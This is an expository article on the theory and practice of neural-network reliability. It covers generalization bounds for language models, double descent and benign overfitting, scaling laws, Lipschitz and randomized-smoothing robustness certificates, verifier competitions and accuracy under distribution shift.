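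Lotfi and colleagues faced three obstacles. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so they treated each whole document as one example. The loss has no upper limit, because it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to the token that actually comes next, so they mixed a little random guessing into every prediction. Describing 124 million parameters takes far too many bits. They therefore froze the random starting weights and trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed recipe expands into changes to the weights. They then rounded these numbers and encoded them compactly.

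The compressed model has a bound of 12.12 bits per token, clearly better than guessing, and a measured loss of 10.53 bits on new text. The bound also guarantees that the model's first choice is correct for at least 3.6 per cent of tokens. The ordinary version of the same model has a much lower measured loss, 4.35 bits, but its bound is 70.76 bits, far worse than guessing. The meaningful bound therefore covers only the compressed model, which often writes ungrammatical text and is too poor to be useful.

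The result is more valuable as an explanation. A network that has memorised random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contains those labels, and nearly every such list takes at least 166,000 bits to describe. The compression bound for that network exceeds 1, as it should, while a network that has found real regularities may have a short description and a small bound. Consistent with this, the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues got worse when they shuffled the tokens within each training sequence. Larger models did not have much worse bounds. A model with 849 million parameters had a bound of 12.01 bits, slightly better than the smaller model's, although its guarantee for the first choice was slightly worse.

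*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of internal features it actively uses, about 24,000 for GPT-2. With a calibration set of 200,000, its bound on GPT-2's loss is 14.84 bits, and the measured loss is 7.37. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, the measured loss is 6.43, and guessing would give 17.97. With a calibration set of 32,000, the GPT-2 bound is no better than guessing.

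The bounds become much tighter when engineers only fine-tune an existing model, because they then need to describe only the change to it. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on tasks whose answers a program can check. They first trained a "teacher" in the usual way, then a "student" to imitate it using very few adjustable values, each rounded to one of five levels. With their 456,285 mathematics problems, a change that fits into 5,000 bits would add only about 6 percentage points to the bound on the error.

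In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The student's accuracy was 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's. The guarantee does not cover the teacher, or tasks from a different source. It also assumes that the original model was fixed before the problems were drawn, which would be false if the model's earlier training data had included some of them.

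A test set would do better in this case. An engineer who held back 10,000 of the mathematics problems, about 2 per cent, could bound the teacher's own error to within 1.2 percentage points of its measured value. Zhu and colleagues similarly observe that if labelled data come from a new source and the choice of model didn't depend on them, the penalty for description length disappears and only a Hoeffding term remains.

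### Can a bound cover the network in use?

Engineers sometimes adapt a language model by changing only its prompt, the instructions placed before each input. The weights stay fixed, so a bound over prompts can cover the system in actual use. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,560 bits to describe, which gives a gap of about 0.10 for 50,000 examples and 1.04 for 500. Bounds that treat all prompts alike can therefore be vacuous when data are scarce, so *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) recommends priors that give likely prompts shorter descriptions.

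Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a way to bound a network's error without modifying the network. They trained a simpler substitute with a good bound on its error, then measured how often the two disagreed on new, unlabelled examples. If the substitute is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time and the two disagree at most 3 per cent of the time, the original network is wrong at most 8 per cent of the time, whatever its size or training procedure. They tested the method on image classifiers and on language models that sort product reviews into positive and negative.

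One kind of substitute can be rebuilt from a small part of the training set, so the remaining examples serve almost as a test set. If 100 of 50,000 examples are enough to rebuild it, the penalty is about 9 points. The method still needs unlabelled examples that were not used in training and come from the right source. It is most attractive when examples are plentiful but labels are expensive, as with hours of unannotated road video. With enough labelled examples, Hoeffding's formula is simpler and usually gives a tighter bound.

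### Measures that rank networks, and limits on any bound

Even a bound that is far too large could help a designer if it were reliably smaller for networks that generalise better. Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different depths, widths, step sizes and other settings, then compared over 40 measures with the actual generalisation gaps. Some measures related to sharpness matched the ranking of the gaps fairly well. Several based on the size of the weights did badly, and Bazinet and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such measures are sometimes larger for networks that generalise better.

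In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum and colleagues then proved that part of this failure is unavoidable. For overparameterised models, no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained model can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data.

Suppose each of a million possible inputs is labelled yes or no by a coin toss, and 1,000 of them form the training set. One learner has the correct answers built in and reproduces all million labels. Another copies the 1,000 training labels and tosses a coin for each of the rest. Both have zero training error, and both lists of labels look random. Someone who sees only the training set and one of the lists can't tell which learner produced it, although the first learner has a true error of zero and the second has one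 of about 50 per cent. An error bound based only on the training set and the list must therefore be at least about 50 per cent to hold for the second learner, which makes it useless for the first.

Knowing the learning algorithm helps, but Gastpar and colleagues also prove that if an overparameterised algorithm performs well on certain sources of data, even a bound that takes the algorithm into account can't be tight for every source. Their results don't affect the test-set bound, which uses additional data. They also don't rule out a bound that is tight for the sources an engineer cares about, such as photographs of roads. To prove one, theorists would have to assume something about those photographs, as the LMS formulas do when they summarise a signal by its correlation matrix R.

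## Can a network's error be predicted without a guarantee?

The LMS formulas predict a filter's average error, and designers find them useful even though they don't limit how large the error can get in a particular run. Theorists can now make similar predictions for linear models that fit noisy training data exactly, and for an idealised kind of very wide network. Engineers predict the error of networks used in practice by training smaller versions, fitting a curve to the results and extending it to the full size.

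### How a model can fit noise and still predict well

Suppose each example has one main input, equal to +1 or −1, and 10,000 minor inputs, each equal to +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The label is the main input plus noise of variance 1, so even a perfect model has a mean squared error of 1. A weighted sum of the inputs has 10,001 weights, so with 100 training examples, infinitely many choices of weights reproduce every label exactly, including the noise. The choice with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution, has a mean squared error of only about 1.02 on new examples.

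The main input's weight is nearly right because all 100 examples help determine it, and its remaining inaccuracy adds about 0.01 to the squared error. The minor inputs' weights fit the noise. They contain a copy of each training example's pattern of signs, scaled to that example's noise, so on that example 10,000 tiny contributions add up to the noise. A new example has a different pattern, so the contributions mostly cancel and add only another 0.01. With 200 minor inputs of the same total variance, the contributions would cancel much less, and the error would roughly double.

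*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm solution by itself if it starts from zero weights and takes small enough steps. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay at zero in every direction orthogonal to those inputs. Which solution gradient descent finds in a nonlinear network is still largely an open question.

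### The peak where parameters equal examples

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive an exact formula for the error of minimum-norm regression. Their model has independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, and the engineer uses p of them and ignores the rest. Let S be the sum of the squared true weights of the inputs in use, U the same sum for the ignored inputs, σ² the variance of the noise and n the number of examples. The expected squared error on new data is

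(U + σ²) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) if p is at most n − 2, and

S × (1 − n/p) + (U + σ²) × (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) if p is at least n + 2.

The error is infinite between these limits. One of the paper's examples has 40 training examples, 100 available inputs, squared weights that add up to 1 and noise with a variance of 0.04. The formula gives the following errors for this case when the engineer picks the inputs at random.

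| Inputs used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

With 40 inputs, exactly one set of weights fits the 40 labels, and those weights are often enormous because they have to match the noise. With more inputs, many sets fit, and the minimum-norm solution can fit the labels with more and smaller weights. The error usually also falls at first, as a very small model gains useful inputs, so Belkin and others named the whole pattern "double descent", though the first fall is missing in this example. Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in neural networks too, both as networks grow and as training continues, according to *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026).

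More parameters help here only because the engineer doesn't know which inputs matter. Suppose the squared weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, rescaled to add up to 1, and the engineer can add the most important inputs first. Then 14 inputs give an error of about 0.12, compared with 0.67 from all 100. An engineer can also remove the peak by adding a penalty on squared weights and tuning its strength. Hastie and colleagues show that a tuned penalty always beats an exact fit when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong. But in another case they analyse, where the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, the error keeps falling as inputs are added, and an exact fit is best for very large models.

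Double descent also conflicts less with traditional statistics than it appears to. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) argues that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of complexity for minimum-norm models. When error is plotted against a measure based on prediction instead, each side of the peak becomes an ordinary U-shaped curve.

### When is overfitting benign?

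Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a minimum-norm model can fit noise exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. Their condition depends on the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix R, the same matrix that governs LMS. With the eigenvalues in descending order, they define two effective ranks for those that remain after the first k:

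r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}, and

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

If m equal eigenvalues remain, both ranks are m. If the eigenvalues are unequal, both are smaller than the number that remain. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least b times n, where b is a constant. Overfitting is benign if, as n grows, three ratios all approach zero:

r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*}.

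In words, the total variance of the inputs must be small compared with n times the largest eigenvalue, so that the model can learn the true weights accurately. There must also be far fewer important directions than examples and far more unimportant ones, and the variances of the unimportant directions must not be too unequal. The noise then spreads thinly over the unimportant directions and adds, up to a constant factor, σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) to the squared error. In the example with 10,000 minor inputs, k* is 1 and R_1 is 10,000, so for 100 examples this expression is 0.01 + 0.01, as before.

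The condition is hard to meet when R is fixed and the number of inputs is infinite. The eigenvalues must then fall only just fast enough for their sum to be finite. If they fall as 1/k², for instance, overfitting is not benign. The condition is much easier to meet when the number of inputs is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. A little independent noise on every input can then provide enough unimportant directions, even if the original eigenvalues fall very quickly.

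These results concern the minimum-norm solution, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for other norms, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values, Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can lead to very different outcomes. An engineer whose method minimises such a norm may therefore need to know more than R to predict the error.

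### Learning curves for very wide networks

Hastie and colleagues also give a formula that predicts the error itself for a given number of examples. In an equivalent form, the calculation starts by finding the number τ for which the terms

s_i = λ_i/(λ_i + τ)

add up to n. Each s_i is the share of the true weight along eigenvector i that the model learns on average. If w_i is that true weight, the expected squared error on new data is approximately

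n/(n − Σs_i²) × (σ² + Σ(1 − s_i)² λ_i w_i²).

In the example with 10,000 minor inputs, this gives an error of about 1.10 for 10 examples, 1.02 for 100 and 1.11 for 1,000. The error rises again at 1,000 because it peaks as the number of examples approaches the number of weights. The calculation needs no training, but it requires more knowledge than the LMS misadjustment, which depends on R only through its diagonal. Here the engineer also has to know the noise and how the true weights line up with the eigenvectors.

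The same calculation works for some neural networks. For small changes in its weights θ, a network's output is approximately linear in them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights and ∇f the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Training this approximation on the squared error is linear regression with the gradients as inputs. The product ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much an update on example x′ changes the output for x. The kernel's eigenvalues, calculated over the distribution of the data, replace those of R in the formula.

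In a very wide network with starting weights of the usual size, each weight has to move only slightly for the output to change a lot. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the linear approximation therefore holds throughout training in the limit of infinite width, which lets theorists accurately predict the average error on new data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) uses this limit to analyse convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. If the correct answer depends only on small patches of the image, these networks can learn it without the enormous number of examples that high-dimensional data normally requires.

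In this limit the hidden layers hardly change during training, so it leaves out much of what practical networks do. The network with two weights a and b that recovered from too large a step size has the kernel (a² + b²)xx′, and it could recover only because a² + b² fell.

In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied its output by 30, the loss fell but the weights barely moved. When they used 0.1 instead, the weights grew and gathered around the smaller network's three directions. Networks that find such directions can need far fewer examples, so predictions based on a fixed kernel often overestimate the error.

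Under a different scaling, the one behind μP, the hidden layers of infinitely wide networks do change during training. Theorists can solve particular cases, such as Gaussian inputs with labels that depend on a few directions of the input, but they have no general method for calculating the error. The fixed kernel may still be useful for fine-tuning, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuned language models stay close to the linear approximation.

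### Scaling laws

For large language models, engineers fit a formula to training results. The most widely used one, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

loss = L₀ + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ,

where p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers train small models of several sizes on different amounts of data and keep the best run for each combination. They then choose the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses, and test it on a larger model that they left out of the fit.

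Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the fit gives L₀ = 2 and a = b = 0.3. A model with 10 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens has a loss of 3.6, with the parameter term and the data term each contributing 0.8. Using ten times as many parameters halves the parameter term, because 10^0.3 is about 2, and using ten times as much data halves the data term. With 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, each term has halved three times, to 0.1, so the forecast loss is 2.2. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so this run takes a million times as much compute as the small one. An engineer could use the same compute to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, but the forecast loss would be 2 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 2.25.

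This kind of comparison has led to expensive mistakes. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their fits that parameters should grow much faster than data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the 2020 advice left several large models, including PaLM, with too little training data. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune the small models.

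Lourie and colleagues find that tuning matters most for accurate prediction. They fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of step size and other training options at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

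Forecasts much further from the data are less reliable, even when the small models are well tuned. In the invented example, the loss is 3.6 at 10 million parameters and 2.8 at 100 million, with 20 tokens per parameter. Another curve passes through the same two points but has L₀ = 1.8, and its loss above L₀ shrinks by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2 with each tenfold increase in parameters. Between the two points, the curves never differ by more than about 0.01. At 10 billion parameters, the first curve gives a loss of 2.20 and the second gives 2.11, and the gap approaches 0.2 as the models grow.

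Lourie and colleagues found the same problem in practice. When they fitted the law to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. This affected a comparison of two positions for the normalisation layers of a Transformer, which keep its internal numbers at a steady size. If each design could have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves predicted that the design that did worse at small sizes would eventually do better, but if both had to have the same irreducible loss, the curves predicted that it would never catch up.

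Theorists would not need to fit the exponents a and b if they could derive them from the data and the architecture. Simon and colleagues say that no current framework can do this reliably across realistic settings, although recent work has made progress.

### From loss to a particular task

A user wants to know whether a model can answer questions about a document or write a working program, which its loss does not directly measure. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict task scores from loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, it worsened with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

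The choice of text used to measure loss could also change the conclusion. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, one of two training collections looked better when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, and the other when they measured it on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices. Some apparent failures may come from the experiments themselves. Scores on a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

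A smooth improvement in accuracy per token can produce a sudden jump in success on a whole task. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and each is correct independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, the success rate rises from 11 to 35 and then to 90 per cent. Someone who had seen only the less accurate models might conclude that the task was out of reach. Researchers can sometimes remove such jumps by scoring each token separately, but a user who needs the whole answer still experiences the jump.

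Loss is a better guide when researchers only want to compare designs. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, whatever their size or architecture. If so, the design that reaches a given loss with less compute is better, even if nobody can predict what a model with that loss will be able to do. In the paper's own tests, the two Transformer designs followed the same trend on several simple tasks. The relationship between loss and capabilities doesn't hold when the training data change, so small experiments are much less useful for choosing data.

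Forecasts of AI progress can predict the average loss on a known mixture of text far more reliably than any particular capability, and rare failures are even harder to predict. If a model makes a dangerous mistake at one token in a million, and each mistake adds 10 bits to the loss on that token, removing all of them would lower the average loss by only 0.00001 bits. No extrapolated loss curve is accurate enough to show a difference that small.

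### Are fitted laws good enough for engineering?

Much of engineering relies on laws that people found by measurement and explained only later. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with Hooke's law for springs, Boyle's law for gases and Ohm's law for electrical resistance. Control engineers also fit models of a plant to data, and the designer of an LMS filter usually has to measure the input correlation matrix R. Being empirical is not reason enough to reject scaling laws, especially since they already help engineers decide how large a model to train and on how much data.

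But engineers also know much about where the older laws fail. Hooke's law holds only up to a certain load, and an engineer can find that load by stretching a sample of the same steel until it no longer springs back. Testing a scaling law this way means training the large model, which is the expense the forecast was meant to avoid. Checking the curve on a medium-sized model helps, but only for sizes up to that one. The LMS formulas also come with stated assumptions, so a designer knows to recalculate when the signal's statistics change. A fitted scaling law comes with no such assumptions, and nobody can calculate the size at which it will stop holding.

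## How does a trained network respond when its inputs are disturbed?

After training, a network is a fixed formula that engineers can inspect in full, so they can try to calculate how far a disturbance of the input can move the output. Control engineers do the same when they find the worst-case gain of a component. For tiny changes to an image's colour values, these calculations now succeed on networks with millions of parameters. They rarely cover the changes caused by a new camera or a snowy road, which are much harder to describe.

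### The gain of a network

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number K for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K |x − x′|

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where f is the network's output. It corresponds to the worst-case gain in the small-gain theorem. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian whenever its score f(x) is positive. A disturbance shorter than |f(x)|/K then can't reverse the answer. With a score of 3 and a K of 2, the detector tolerates any change of length less than 1.5.

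For images, the length of a disturbance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values. Researchers often test a length of 36/255, or about 0.14. A change of that length could alter one value by 36 of the 255 steps between 0 and 1, or every value by about two thirds of a step.

For a single layer, K is the norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input vector. The usual activation functions never increase distances, so the product of all the layers' norms is an upper limit on K for the whole network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states this limit formally. The product is easy to calculate but often far larger than K. Ten layers of norm 2 give a limit of 1,024, and a detector with a score of 3 would then have a guaranteed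 tolerance of only about 0.003.

Different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose every odd layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and every even layer does the opposite. Each layer has a norm of 2, but each consecutive pair cancels out, so the true K is 1. For a similar reason, the small-gain theorem was too strict for the three-stage plant.

The product also doesn't account for the activation function's effect. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), which is |x|. Both of its layers have a norm of √2, so the product is 2, but |x| never changes faster than x, so K is 1. The product is too large because it includes both units, though only one is active at a time. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the product has to hold for any activation function that doesn't stretch distances.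 If the two units computed absolute values instead, the output would be 2|x| and the product would be exact.

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman, 2018) showed that calculating the Lipschitz constant K exactly is NP-hard even for two layers, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large network. The paper's estimate treats neighbouring layers in pairs, which accounts for some of the cancellation between them and gives significantly lower limits on K.

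### Small average error, large worst-case error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail, like the school bus that AlexNet labelled "ostrich". Recht's sum of twenty coin tosses helps explain how a network with a low average error can be so sensitive. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and for small changes the network's score responds roughly like a weighted sum of them. Suppose all the weights are the same size and each value changes by one step in a random direction. Most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 388 times the effect of a single change, 388 being the square root of 150,528. Someone who knows the weights can choose each direction so that all the effects add up, which makes the total about 388 times larger than random changes typically do.

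Ordinary photographs almost never contain such a pattern, so accuracy on a test set doesn't measure how the network responds to one. Engineers can attack their own network and train it on the results, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) warn in *LipNeXt* that a network that resists today's attacks may still fail against better ones. A proof would rule out any successful attack within the stated radius.

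### Building the limit into the network

One way to get a proof is to design the network so that the product of norms is close to the true K. Orthogonal matrices are tables of weights that only rotate or reflect a list of numbers, so they preserve every distance and have a norm of exactly 1. If every layer is orthogonal, the product is 1 however many layers there are. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single run of the network then gives both an answer and a guaranteed radius.

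Hu and colleagues prove that a filter sliding over a single-channel image preserves all distances only if it shifts the whole image, with or without a change of sign. Their network, LipNeXt, therefore replaces the usual filters with shifts. Its training updates keep the weights orthogonal, which made it practical to train networks with one to two billion parameters.

Researchers compare such networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a proof at the stated radius. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading 2025 network of the same kind, using figures from Hu and colleagues.

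| Images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 0.14 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 52.3% | 0.14 | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

Networks with these proofs are much less accurate on ImageNet than unrestricted ones. An unrestricted classifier that *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from reaches 88.6 per cent, about 32 points more than the better LipNeXt network. Raising the radius from 0.14 to 1 lowers ordinary accuracy by another 16 points.

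Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If two pictures with different correct answers are only 0.2 apart, no classifier can certify both at a radius of 0.14. But much of the loss seems to come from the difficulty of fitting the data with such a restricted network, and larger networks help with this. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent.

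### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a network without knowing anything about its weights. The computer adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the network on many noisy copies of the picture, and returns the most frequent answer. This whole procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. If the original network gives the winning answer with probability p, and there are only two possible answers, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within a radius of

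σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a bell curve has probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the least favourable case, in which a flat boundary separates the two answers. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the winning side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud of copies. A disturbance moves the whole cloud towards the boundary, and the winning answer keeps its majority until the centre reaches it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that the guarantee is tight, meaning that no larger radius would be safe for every network with the same p.

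Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from a sample, and the formula needs a lower confidence bound on p instead of the observed share. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the observed share is 1, which would make the radius infinite. The lower bound at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius would be 1.91.

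The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, much as the PAC-Bayes bounds cover a randomised network. The original network may still change its answer after a tiny disturbance, so engineers have to deploy the voting procedure to keep the guarantee. They also need a network that works on very noisy pictures, because at σ = 0.5 the standard deviation of the noise is half the full range of a colour value. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes results for a related method that uses a different kind of noise. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed network with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of 10.6 per cent at the smallest radius listed, hardly better than guessing. Training on noisy images raised it to 55.7 per cent. Engineers can also put a diffusion model, which removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier, as *Beyond Classification*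 (2025) describes.

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 49 per cent of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, a higher share than LipNeXt certifies in 2026 at a radius of 0.14. But LipNeXt's certificates are certain and take one run of the network, while smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image. At 10,000 runs per image, certifying every frame from a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would require 300,000 runs a second. The Laplace-bridged method makes certification nearly ten times faster, but the computing load would still be heavy for a car.

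### Bounding the output over a region

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a required property of the output. It tries either to prove that the property holds throughout the region or to find a counterexample. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, which has to hold everywhere, the verifier's result applies only to that region, so it can be much more precise.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output of the network that computes |x| stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Bound propagation, one of the two main techniques for such proofs, carries ranges forward through the layers. Each hidden unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that their sum lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. A sum of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once, but the method doesn't account for both units depending on the same x.

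Branching solves this by splitting the region at x = 0. In each half, one unit is always zero, so the sum lies between 0 and 1 and the property holds. Better bounds can also make the split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, max(x, 0) is at most (1 + x)/2 and max(−x, 0) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels, leaving an upper bound of 1 on the sum.

Larger networks usually need both techniques. Bounds alone are quick to compute, but they come from a relaxed version of the problem and may leave the original undecided. Branching can settle it exactly, given enough time, but 50 units that could each be active or inactive produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Good verifiers use tight bounds to rule out most cases early.

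Research groups compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. This 95 per cent share makes the technology look more capable than it is, because 1,080 of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers. The following table gives α,β-CROWN's results for some of the problem sets. The last two sets were in a separate track.

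| Problem set | Parameters per network | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Small image Transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to prove. Some of the VGG-16 problems disturb only a single pixel, whereas the Transformer problems allow every colour value to change by one step. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound, and the organisers had removed the Transformer problems that a simple method could prove.

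*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again. The runner-up was Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The largest network was still VGG-16, which is much smaller than current language models with billions of parameters.

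Verifiers can also be wrong. The 2025 competition included 50 problems designed to test them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but two other programs reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them. The organisers counted these proofs as errors when they allowed a rounding tolerance of one in a million, but not when they required the counterexamples to violate the property exactly on their own hardware. The same network can give slightly different outputs on different chips, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs. In 2026 the organisers specified which software version to use for checking, which makes the verdicts reproducible but doesn't solve this problem.

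### When the source of the data changes

All these certificates cover small regions around a given input, and natural changes are often much larger. Brightening every colour value in an ImageNet picture by 10 of its 255 steps is barely noticeable, but the change has a length of about 15, far outside a radius of 1. A radius of 1 can also be too large. If a distant pedestrian covers 50 pixels and differs from the background by 20 steps in each colour, a change of length 0.96 can erase the pedestrian. A detector with a certificate of radius 1 for the original picture would be guaranteed to still report a pedestrian after the change.

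Changing the shape of the region only partly helps. Gaussian smoothing certifies regions that are equally wide in every direction, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that produce other shapes. But a distribution shift changes which pictures the network receives, so there may be no original picture to draw a region around.

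Even a very small shift in the source of the test images can lower a network's accuracy. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set as close as possible to the original source of CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of networks. The same team then repeated the original procedures for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested more models. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. For comparison, Hoeffding's formula allows an error of 1.2 points with 10,000 test images, provided they come from the right source.

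The ranking of the models stayed almost the same on the new test sets, and each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If the drops had come from overfitting to the original test images, which researchers had used for years to choose between models, the latest gains should have mostly disappeared on the new sets. Recht and colleagues had already concluded in 2018 that the networks were sensitive to minute natural variations in the data.

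The straight-line relationship helps in choosing a model, since the model that does best on the old data probably also does best on the new data, but it doesn't predict the size of the drop for a new source. To find the line, the researchers first had to collect and label the new images.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Engineers often have plenty of unlabelled data from where a network is used. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which uses such data to adjust the result of an earlier test. Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 2 per cent of daytime pictures and 12 per cent of night-time pictures. Its error is 4 per cent on a labelled test set in which a fifth of the pictures were taken at night. If half the unlabelled pictures from a new fleet of cars were taken at night, the adjusted estimate is 7 per cent.

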